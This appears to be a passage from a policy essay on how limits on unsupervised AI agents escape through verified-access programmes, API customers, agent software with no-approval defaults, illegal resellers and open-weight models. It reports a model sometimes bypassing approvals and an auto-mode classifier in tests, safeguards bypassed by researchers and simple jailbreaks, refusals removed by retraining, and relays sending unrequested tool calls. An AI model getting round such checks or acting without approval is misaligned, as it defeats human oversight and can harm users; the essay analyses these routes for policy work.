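Anthropic continues to monitor customers after approving them. By default, it keeps data from Mythos for 30 days to look for misuse, and people can review what its automated systems flag. Some customers are exempt, and Anthropic is developing a system that would let eligible organizations store the data themselves. Anthropic prohibits extortion and denial-of-service attacks in every tier, and it can withdraw access.

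The programme enforces some rules through software and relies on participants' assurances for others. If an organization using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, all its approved workspaces lose their special access until it is back within the limit. But Anthropic relies on the organization to state that it has carried out background checks, and on a red team to confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance.

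Biologists have had to wait longer for access. In August, Anthropic was still limiting biology and chemistry researchers to Opus models, although it had enrolled the first participants in a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. R&D World reported that in September the program was open by invitation to selected US organizations. Life scientists can now apply for access to Mythos 5.2 with safeguards suited to professional research.

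Customers can also benefit from Mythos without controlling it. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code, would run on Mythos 5. Users receive a list of vulnerabilities and suggested fixes, but they cannot give Mythos other instructions, and a person must approve every fix before it is applied. This approval requirement is an autonomy cap, although it covers only one product.

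### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started a similar programme on 5 February 2026, alongside its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) supports checking who is asking because a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a defender or an attacker, which is much the same reason Wybitul gives.

The programme began with automated identity checks. In April, OpenAI added more tiers for customers who could show they worked in cyber defense, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individuals verify their own identity, and companies can request access for a whole team.

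The highest tier gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained to be more permissive about security work such as vulnerability research. At first, only vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers could use it. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported that OpenAI planned to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Those numbers were targets for the whole programme, so they do not show how many people could use GPT-5.4-Cyber.

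OpenAI's usage policies still bar users with trusted access from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, or testing systems without authorization. OpenAI also uses classifiers to look for suspicious activity. By choosing whom to trust, OpenAI and Anthropic have become what Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) calls a new power center in the industry.

### No identity check for unattended work

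Both companies' verification programmes restrict subject matter, not autonomy as such. Anthropic states that its cyber programme "adjusts only our cyber safeguards".

Neither these programmes nor the three usage policies require customers to prove their identity before letting an agent work unattended for a long time. OpenAI's 2025 guidance says that users of ChatGPT agent must be at least 18 but mentions no identity check. OpenAI does check identity for other purposes. It examines applicants' identity, affiliation and research purpose before granting trusted access for biology. It also verifies some organizations that use its API, and the reasons it gives for refusing them concern identity and eligibility, such as an expired document or a photo that does not match a selfie.

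Anthropic and OpenAI know that their models can work alone for long periods. At the June launch, Anthropic said Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could work autonomously for longer than any earlier Claude model, and it opened Fable to everyone the same day. When OpenAI introduced its trusted-access programme, it said models could now work alone for hours or even days. Anthropic's tests before the September release found that the new model could still sometimes bypass approvals and auto mode's classifier. This risk exists in any field where the model works autonomously, but Anthropic restricted the model's use only in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

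One likely reason is that so many customers find long unattended work useful. Fable 5's subject-matter classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, whereas an identity check for unattended work would affect anyone who wanted to give an agent a large task and leave it to work alone.

Verification limits delegation when the unattended task is restricted. A company that wants to test its network overnight with Mythos needs approval first, so fewer people can delegate that task to the most capable model.

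How far this reduces the unilateralist's curse depends on who decides inside each approved organization. Suppose some kind of overnight testing has a value of −3, a single wrong approval causes the full harm, and each decider's errors are as large as those of the users in the earlier example. If about 200 organizations, the size of Project Glasswing in June, each made one independent decision, the chance that at least one wrongly allowed the testing would be about 24%, compared with near certainty for a million users. If each organization instead let 25 approved employees decide independently, the chance would rise above 99% because there would be 5,000 deciders.

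Vetting could also help by selecting people with better judgment. If the 5,000 employees' errors were typically a quarter smaller, the chance of a wrong grant would fall to about 15%. But certifications and background checks, like the biosafety certificates in Wybitul's proposal, are weak evidence of good judgment. Requiring a responsible person to authorize each test is more useful, because it adds a second judgment. But that person authorizes the test as a whole, and the agent may then take hundreds of steps that no one approves.

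### How the US government overruled Anthropic

The state can reverse a provider's decision about access. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, the US government imposed export controls that took both models offline. The controls barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from using them, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access Following US Export Control* (2026).

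According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order aimed at foreign nationals took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore suspended both models for everyone, including American users. Its other models stayed available.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic complied but disagreed with the decision. It tested several less capable models, including some from OpenAI, and found that they could produce the same results. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but if it is correct, the suspension did little to keep those abilities from attackers.

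The government also had some reason to doubt that the safeguards were ready. A week before the launch, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model's hacking abilities, and that it knew of no other developer that had. At the launch, the company judged its new safeguards strong enough for general release.

On 30 June, four days after approving the partial return of Mythos 5, the government lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

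The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic says it promised to give the government early access to major new models and their safeguards, and to report significant ways around those safeguards quickly. It says it also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. None of these changes limited how long Fable could work without supervision.

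The government has kept a role in deciding who gets Mythos. It helps review applicants for Specialized Access, and Anthropic developed the life-sciences programme with it. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organizations while Anthropic coordinated with the government on wider access. Other providers may face similar demands. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, says in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that AI developers and their customers need to consider whether to check users' nationality. Identity checks could therefore become more common for reasons unrelated to how much autonomy users give their agents.

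Requiring approval from both a firm and a government makes harmful releases rarer, but it also blocks more good ones. Suppose the two judge independently, with errors as large as those in the earlier examples. A harmful release (value −1) would get past both about 2.5% of the time, compared with 16% for the firm alone. At least one would reject a beneficial release (value +1) 29% of the time, instead of 16%. Both effects would be smaller in practice, because the government and Anthropic reviewed much of the same evidence together.

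## What escapes through API customers and resellers

Permission modes are part of the provider's own products and don't apply to agents that developers build themselves and connect to Claude or GPT through the API. The simplest way around a provider's default is therefore to buy API access from that provider.

### Who decides when the developer writes the software

An API customer's program sends the model a request and a list of tools it may use, such as one that runs commands. The model replies with text or with a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and what to do with it. Nothing happens to the customer's files until the customer's program acts on that message. The program can run the command, ask a person or refuse, and the provider has no part in that decision. The program then usually returns the result so that the model can choose its next step.

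The provider still controls its own side of the exchange. It may have trained the model to check before an irreversible step, and it can run classifiers on requests and replies or suspend the account. But it can rarely tell whether anyone approved a command. The next request looks much the same whether an engineer confirmed a deletion or a script ran it automatically.

Providers can recognize dangerous subject matter more easily than excessive autonomy. In a study of people who used its models for cyber operations, through the API as well as Claude Code, Anthropic rated 33% of them medium or high risk in the first half of the period and 56% in the second. The study covers only people Anthropic detected, but it shows that the company's monitoring reaches API customers. A well-meaning developer who gives an agent too much freedom is harder to spot because the requests are ordinary.

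### What OpenClaw users escape

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people run on their own computers and can instruct through messaging apps. Users choose which provider's model it uses. Suppose someone connects it to Claude through the API and asks it to free up space on a laptop.

| Limit | Does it still apply? |
| --- | --- |
| Claude's training | Yes. The model may ask before deleting files, but nothing forces it to |
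| Classifiers for restricted subjects | Yes, but deleting files is not a restricted subject |
| Anthropic's usage policy | Yes, as a promise. The user is responsible for the agent |
| Account checks and suspension | Yes |
| Claude Code's permission modes, including auto mode's classifier | No |
| An employer's settings for Claude Code | No, although the employer may control the laptop in other ways |
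| Approval prompts | Only if OpenClaw's own settings require them |

By default, those settings let commands run on the user's machine without approval, which *Exec approvals*, part of OpenClaw's documentation, calls "YOLO mode." Users can require approval instead. A strict option also asks for approval of commands that contain their own code, such as a one-line Python program, and does not automatically save permanent approval for them. However, OpenClaw keeps these rules in a file on the user's computer, where the provider can neither see nor change them.

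A Claude Code user has to enable bypassPermissions and accept a warning to get freedom similar to OpenClaw's default. Leakage through outside software therefore isn't limited to the most optimistic users. Some people may choose OpenClaw for convenience and never think about approvals, leaving that decision to its maintainers, who do not train the model.

Every maker of agent software adds a decider in this way. In the earlier example, about 500 independent deciders create a roughly even chance of a wrong grant, so a few hundred software makers could undo much of the gain from having only five providers.

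### Restrictions on outside agents

Providers have restricted outside agents mainly by limiting which subscriptions cover them. Anthropic's subscriptions have a fixed monthly price, and many OpenClaw users were running agents that used far more than typical chat does. Anthropic first blocked outside tools from posing as Claude Code, according to *The End of the Claude Subscription Hack*. On 4 April 2026, it stopped covering OpenClaw and similar agents under subscriptions' included usage. Hongkiat's *Anthropic Just Closed the OpenClaw Subscription Loophole* explains that people could still use Claude with OpenClaw if they paid for the extra usage. Within hours, developers were sharing a workaround.

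Anthropic attributed the change to engineering constraints. TechDefused's *Anthropic cuts off Claude Code subscribers from third party AI agents* reports that OpenClaw's creator, who had joined Anthropic's main competitor, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own product before locking out the open-source alternative.

Whatever the motive, the restriction does not limit what OpenClaw may do without approval. It does make long runs more expensive, because the user pays for everything the agent processes, so some users may delegate less. But a closely supervised agent costs as much to run as an unsupervised one, and the price would do little to prevent something as quick as the PocketOS deletion.

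Google locked some paying customers out of Antigravity, its coding tool, after they connected it to OpenClaw, according to complaints on its developer forum. One user in the thread *Account Restricted Without WARNING* quoted a term that forbids using the service "in connection with products not provided by us". Another user, in *Please stop banning paid Antigravity subscribers for using OpenClaw (Error 403)*, warned that power users would take their money elsewhere and noted that the Chinese developers Kimi and MiniMax were advertising their compatibility with OpenClaw. The posts suggest that some of the heaviest users of agents know which rivals would welcome them, though they don't show how many customers left.

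### Authorized intermediaries

Many people use a model through another company that has the provider's permission. Cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock sell access to several providers' models, and software firms such as Cursor build products on them. Routing services such as OpenRouter let a developer use many models through one account. The largest figures available are for OpenRouter, which reports more than 10 million users. *KeyPooling* (2026) cites an estimate that in May 2026 OpenRouter handled about 2% of the world's language-model tokens, the pieces of text that models process.

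*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authorized channels from what it calls shadow APIs. An authorized channel typically has a verifiable company behind it, documents where it sends requests, and operates only where the provider allows. A shadow API sells access through the seller's own credentials, does not document where requests go, and serves customers in places where the provider forbids access.

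Even when an intermediary is authorized, the provider may not know who the user is. When a Cursor customer starts an agent under Cursor's own account with Anthropic, Anthropic receives the request and the proposed commands, but it learns the customer's identity only if Cursor shares it. Cursor is then the company best placed to check that identity, and it also sets the product's defaults.

Providers hold the companies that build on their models responsible for following the usage policy, but that does not mean they check every end user. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, wants policymakers to extend "Know Your Vendor" and ownership-disclosure requirements "down the full chain of AI resellers and enterprise customers". These requirements would help enforce bans on particular buyers or countries, but they would not cover how closely buyers supervise their agents.

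### How large illegal resale is

An unauthorized reseller typically pools many accounts with a provider, gives customers its own access keys and forwards their requests. In *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, Markovic (2026) reports that the security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 of these forwarding servers, or relays, in eight days of scanning data, and that the total later passed 80,000. The relays helped people in China use American models that providers do not offer there.

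Traffic gives a better idea of use than server counts, which don't measure the number of customers and may rise partly because the later search was longer. More than 4,000 internet addresses in mainland China and Hong Kong connected to one group of 304 relays and uploaded about 14 terabytes through them in eight days. Team Cymru could not read the requests, so it does not know what people were using the models for.

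Providers can count the fraudulent accounts they detect. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and collect its answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. They reached Claude through commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once across Anthropic's API and outside cloud platforms. Anthropic has a commercial interest in publicizing this copying, but it is one of the few organizations able to see the accounts.

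Academic papers provide a rare estimate of how common shadow APIs are among researchers. Zhang and colleagues found 92 projects from two 2024 AI conferences whose public code used language-model APIs, and 21 of them used at least one shadow API. In a wider search, they found 17 shadow APIs in the code for 187 papers, most of whose authors worked in places where providers restrict access, such as China. Researchers who publish their code are not typical customers, but nearly a quarter is a high share for a group with good reason to care which model it uses.

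Low prices help explain the demand. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes discounts of 70% to 90% on official prices and lists professors, students, developers and hobbyists among the buyers. The trade is also conducted openly. An occupant of one Beijing office building, quoted in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, said about six of its some 30 tenants were selling access to Claude.

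Other projects repackage the free access that providers offer through their websites and apps. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 513 open-source projects that turn such access into an independent API, 93% of them created in 2026. Of the 62 services whose terms they could examine, 58 explicitly forbid at least one of the practices involved. Ten projects account for 89% of the stars that GitHub users gave the group, so most of the 513 may have few users.

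Some resellers use stolen accounts. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) cites findings by Google's threat-intelligence group that some victims lost more than $100,000 in a day, and that some losses reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access. Researchers' decoy systems recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026, in a campaign that Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* links to commercial resale.

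The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has linked resale to cyberattacks. On 24 November 2026, its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* described a rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes the NCSC's explanation that attackers were combining automated attack software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The quoted passage does not give the share of attacks that relied on each.

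These attackers make the same delegation decision as the well-meaning optimists of the unilateralist's curse, though they intend harm. Like legitimate API customers, they use their own software to determine when a person steps in. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC also found that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case for putting defenses where attacks arrive.

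### What resale gets around

Resale mainly defeats limits that depend on who the customer is. A provider that checks an account holder's identity learns nothing about the people who buy access from that account holder. To ban one of those people, the provider must first find the account they use, and they can then buy access from another reseller.

A reseller with a verified account could in principle give all its customers the looser safeguards meant for one approved security team, but most of the evidence of resale concerns models that anyone in a permitted country can use. Programmes such as Anthropic's also limit the number of users and monitor approved customers, so an account that suddenly served hundreds of outside users would stand out.

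Resale does much less to help people escape autonomy limits, because an ordinary API customer can already let an agent run without approval. If each of the 4,000 addresses that Team Cymru observed belonged to a different person deciding independently, the risk that any of them would wrongly let an agent act without approval would be no greater than among 4,000 lawful API customers.

Resale would matter more if providers placed autonomy caps on the API itself. For example, a provider might limit how many commands an account can request before its owner confirms that someone is supervising. A reseller could keep each account below that limit by spreading one customer's requests across thousands of accounts.

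The model's own safeguards are harder to escape. If the reseller forwards a request to the real Claude, Claude's training and Anthropic's classifiers still apply, but the provider loses some context. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in the research organization's catalogue of attack techniques, notes that resellers mix traffic from different accounts and cloud platforms, which can make malicious activity hard to detect. A classifier processing one suspicious request may be unable to link it to the same person's other requests.

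Customers cannot be sure they are getting the real model either. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 relay services that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both by asking questions that the official models usually answer correctly and cheaper models often miss. Seven of the ten low-price services gave answers that differed measurably from the official model's, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. The sample was small and not random, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The relays whose answers differed may also have changed the instructions rather than the model.

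Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints to identify the underlying model, and 11 failed. On a set of medical questions, a model that scored about 84% through Google's own API scored about 37% through the three shadow APIs they tested. Safety was also unpredictable, with some endpoints giving less harmful answers than the official model and others scoring nearly twice as high for harmfulness. A buyer may therefore escape the provider's safeguards without getting the provider's model, and an unreliable substitute could be a particularly poor choice for an agent that nobody supervises.

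The reseller can also interfere with the decision to delegate. In the first round of tests, four of the 20 services returned tool calls even though the request had disabled tools. Wu and colleagues never ran these calls, but an agent that automatically runs whatever it receives would have done so against its developer's instructions. None of the services returned such calls when the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, and the researchers found no confirmed case of a service inserting malicious content in 3,332 answers. They could not determine what caused the unwanted calls. They recommend that developers enforce tool permissions in their own software, which is also the only place where an API customer's approval rules take effect.

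### Cutting off the supply

Resold requests still reach the provider's servers, so the provider can stop them by closing the accounts that carry them. Anthropic has built tools to detect coordinated activity across many accounts, and it shares technical evidence with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities. It has also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters most often exploited. Team Cymru gave the affected providers the addresses of the relays it had identified.

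There is clearer evidence that enforcement has disrupted individual accounts than that it has shrunk the resale market. Anthropic says that when it bans one of these accounts, a new one takes its place. Four of the 17 shadow APIs in Zhang and colleagues' study have closed, but the study does not attribute the closures to enforcement. The first relays that Team Cymru confirmed were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so none could shut most of them down. If bans made resale much riskier, sellers would probably have to charge more. Discounts of up to 90% suggest that replacement accounts remain cheap, although sellers can also charge less by substituting weaker models.

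Even partial enforcement is useful against harms that users cause separately, since closing an account stops the damage its users would have done until they find another. But if a single agent could harm everyone, the provider has to act before the first user causes that harm, and the detected frauds were often large by the time anyone stopped them.

Resellers can also pass on a new model almost immediately. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Defenders therefore get no adaptation buffer against resold access, although the resold model still has its safeguards. Closing the accounts ended that access but could not recover the answers already collected. A developer that trains its own model on those answers no longer needs the provider's permission for anything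 that model does.

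## What escapes through open-weight models

DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the developers that Anthropic caught collecting Claude's answers, publish the weights of their own models. Anyone with enough computing power can download these models, connect them to tools and decide for themselves what the models may do without approval.

### A decision nobody can reverse

Someone who runs OpenClaw on Claude is still subject to Anthropic's classifiers, and Anthropic can suspend the account. Neither limit applies to a downloaded model. As Toh and Jain point out, a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor how people use each copy, limit the number of requests, update the safeguards or retire the model.

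A downloaded model keeps the effects of its training, including any tendency to refuse dangerous requests or to check before deleting something. But users can train it further, which can remove these tendencies cheaply. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes trained refusals as "often easily reversible" by anyone who has the weights. Users can also share their modified copies, so a developer's safety tests may not apply to the version somebody else runs.

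Approval prompts come from the software around the model, so a user can keep them after changing models. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, ranked second, behind Claude Fable 5, on one coding benchmark that tested it inside Claude Code. But users of open-weight models can just as easily choose software that never asks for approval.

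Publishing the weights is therefore the last decision a developer makes about a model's use, and it applies to every user. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In October, Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). These measures were temporary or one-time. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, still require organizations to register before using their most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

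Z.ai's two weeks of work seem to have achieved little. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.

The unilateralist's curse applies to these releases too, and because nobody can undo them, the risk grows with every new model. In the earlier example, the chance that at least one of five firms wrongly approves an option with a value of −3 is about 0.7%. If each firm faces ten such decisions over several years, with independent errors, the chance of at least one harmful release is 1 − F(3)^50, or about 6.5%. After such a release, everyone who downloads the model can decide how much autonomy to give it, so N is again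 the number of users.

### How far open models trail closed ones

How much this undermines providers' limits depends on what open-weight models can do. Several organizations estimated in 2026 how many months the best ones trail the best closed models. Epoch AI, a research institute, combined scores from many benchmarks, and its researcher Barry did the same for hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used its own tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at long agent tasks, and Raschka (2026) used a general index of ability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* In December, AISI followed up its July study with *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

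| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, May | General ability, averaged over January to May | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| CAISI, spring | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Raschka, December | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months when the weights came out, 3 a month later |
| Mozilla, September | Long agent tasks | About 4.4 months |
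| AISI, July | Hacking, with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October | Hacking, with GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December | Simulated network attacks by Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 4.5 months |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as catching up. For each day in its study, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It recalculated the scores many times from resampled data and counted an open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. By this test, open models lagged by four months. When Epoch instead required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

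The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. Raschka counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score, which measures the gap just after a new release has narrowed it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open-weight model appeared in between. Epoch's average includes these waiting periods.

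AISI's December figure depends on which release date one uses. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own services about four and a half months after Anthropic launched Mythos 5, but didn't publish the weights until nearly two weeks after that. The lag was almost five months if measured to the publication of the weights, when Moonshot lost control of the model.

The choice of test can matter even more. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the frontier overall. On 70 short hacking tasks, AISI found it comparable to a model released five months earlier. But in a simulated attack on a company network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking even when it was released. Kimi K3's results were also uneven. By Raschka's measure, it was only about three months behind when its weights came out, yet NIST, CAISI's parent agency,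 reports that it never achieved the most severe type of exploit in 41 attempts. The most capable models achieved it in 20 of 41 on average.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness in hacking. A model trained on a closed rival's answers would probably learn least about the subjects that the rival's safeguards block. If so, distillation may get around limits on autonomy more easily than limits on subject matter, because ordinary coding sessions already show how to carry out a long task.

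The evidence on long tasks fits this idea, though it is thin. Mozilla analyzed data from METR, a nonprofit that estimates the longest task an AI model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. That limit was doubling every 5.5 months for the best closed models. With open-weight models 4.4 months behind, the best closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long. If a closed model can manage a 12-hour task half the time, the best open-weight model can manage one of about seven hours, which is enough for an agent to work through the night without supervision.

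AISI's network simulations also test whether a model can keep working towards a goal. One, a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI has few such simulations and treats them as weaker evidence than its short tasks. When a model stalls, AISI cannot tell whether it lacks a hacking skill or has lost track of a long plan.

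It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. According to Mozilla, the length of task that open-weight models could handle was doubling every 3.9 months, and they would catch up with closed models in about 11 months if both kept improving at the same rates. AISI's July estimate of the lag was also shorter than the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025. But Epoch's estimate of four months is slightly longer than its average of three for 2023 to 2025. *Prediction*, an analysis of 18 benchmarks by the company Doubleword, found that the average lag stayed almost constant at just under five months. The gap narrowed considerably in coding but widened in other areas.

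The gap may be larger than these benchmarks suggest. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers optimize more for public ones. Epoch also leaves out unreleased closed models, but this matters less here because users cannot delegate to them.

### What it costs to run one and who does

The largest open-weight models are too big for a personal computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of it. Even at four bits per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill 18 data-center chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A user might rent three eight-chip servers, which would cost about $1,700 a day at an assumed $3 per chip per hour. GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion parameters, would need about 160 gigabytes, or two of these chips.

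Most people can avoid this expense by paying a hosting company for the text the model processes. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices, so other hosts may charge more or less. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro in December's tests cost about $42. That figure excludes the cost of failed attempts, and most attempts failed.

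These prices will deter few people who want an unsupervised agent. Setting one up takes some skill, but a user who already has agent software may only need to select a different model.

Open-weight models have only recently become useful for delegated work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) described the two months to late August as "a breakout period for open source AI". They argue that almost nobody used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. The share of delegated work that runs on open-weight models is unclear. Hosting companies can count the tokens they process, but those counts alone do not distinguish agents from chatbots or show how often anyone approved an agent's actions.

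Some users seem to care little about who made their model. GLM-5.3 Flash became popular on OpenRouter and other platforms under the name Ox Alpha before Z.ai confirmed it had made the model. People who choose models this way could escape a provider's limits without intending to. Attackers have clearer motives for avoiding those limits, and the NCSC lists cheap open models among the tools behind this autumn's rise in attacks.

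### How much time a cap buys

If a harmful kind of autonomy requires a frontier model, closed providers can delay it by all capping it, but only until an open-weight model is good enough, which currently takes roughly four to seven months. The caps cause no delay if today's open-weight models are already good enough.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a case of the first kind. Zero Energy is a simulated network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards off, both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 failed in all 12 of their attempts. AISI expects open-weight models to match today's most capable closed models during 2027.

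Suppose that letting an agent with this ability test networks unattended could cause a disaster, and that every closed provider blocks such testing. If defenders need D months from the ability's first appearance to fix the weaknesses it exploits, and open-weight models acquire the ability after L months, the dangerous period lasts D − L months instead of D. At an assumed average rate of 0.1 disasters a month during that period, chosen to illustrate the effect of the lag, the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.1(D − L)), or zero if L is at least D.

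| Months defenders need | No cap | Cap, with a lag of 4 months | Cap, with a lag of 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 45% | 18% | 0% |
| 12 | 70% | 55% | 39% |
| 24 | 91% | 86% | 82% |

The same cap helps a lot if defenders can finish in six months, but hardly at all if they need two years. The table may overstate the danger after the lag ends, because fewer people might use the open-weight model than would have used the closed one. But the earlier leakage calculation showed that a few users can be enough when one act could harm everyone.

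Defenders have made some use of the lag. Fasano and colleagues say that Project Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. But a fix protects people only once they have installed it, and publishing the fix can reveal the flaw to attackers.

*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) tested the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. A cap on closed models would not delay someone who lets an open-weight agent do this.

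Careless deletions do not require a frontier model either. Anyone can already use an open-weight model to run an agent on a live database without approval. A cap on autonomy could still prevent many such accidents among users who stay with closed providers, but it would not protect the customers of a company that switches to an open-weight model.

### Who can still say no

For most users of open-weight models, the hosting company is the closest equivalent to a provider. Hosts can monitor requests, block some of them and close accounts, but a customer can move to another host or rent the hardware. Hosts may also choose to block very little. When AISI tested an unmodified Kimi K3.1 Pro through an API, the model refused none of the attack tasks. It matched Mythos 5 in these simulations even though Moonshot had removed hacking data, but AISI did not test exploit writing, the skill Moonshot had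 tried to reduce.

A service can refuse an AI agent whatever model the agent runs on. On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan told analysts that it would not let outside AI agents into customers' accounts to act for them. *The Insider Problem* (Brown, 2026) cites CNBC's report that JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, called such access "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". The bank does not allow third parties to log in with a customer's credentials. An agent can still see some information, such as a balance, through an intermediary like Plaid, but it cannot send money or pay a bill.

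JPMorgan's refusal applies to all customers, from the most optimistic to the most careful, and switching to an open-weight model does not get around it. But it protects only what JPMorgan controls, and the bank can enforce it against an agent that logs in with a customer's password only if it recognizes the agent. The refusal also centralizes the decision in another large firm with its own commercial interests. JPMorgan is testing an agent called Smart Cash that predicts customers' cash flow and moves their money.

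A service can also give agents limited access instead of none. Brown describes a proposal by Nadim Abdo, a Microsoft vice president, that every agent should have its own identity, start with no authority and receive only the access its task requires, for as long as the task lasts. An agent that handles expenses could approve a routine reimbursement but not access payroll. Someone might still trick it into approving a fake claim, but the damage would be smaller. These limits work outside the model, so a user cannot remove them by retraining it. Microsoft sells products for setting them.

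### Whether developers should publish the weights

Toh and Jain would keep frontier models' weights private. Before deciding how widely to release a model, they would test whether its safeguards survive attempts to remove them through further training. This seems a better test for open-weight models than checking whether the original version refuses a request. They also note that the US telecommunications agency, NTIA, found in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. The agency advised the government to prepare to monitor open-weight models and to act if their abilities grew.

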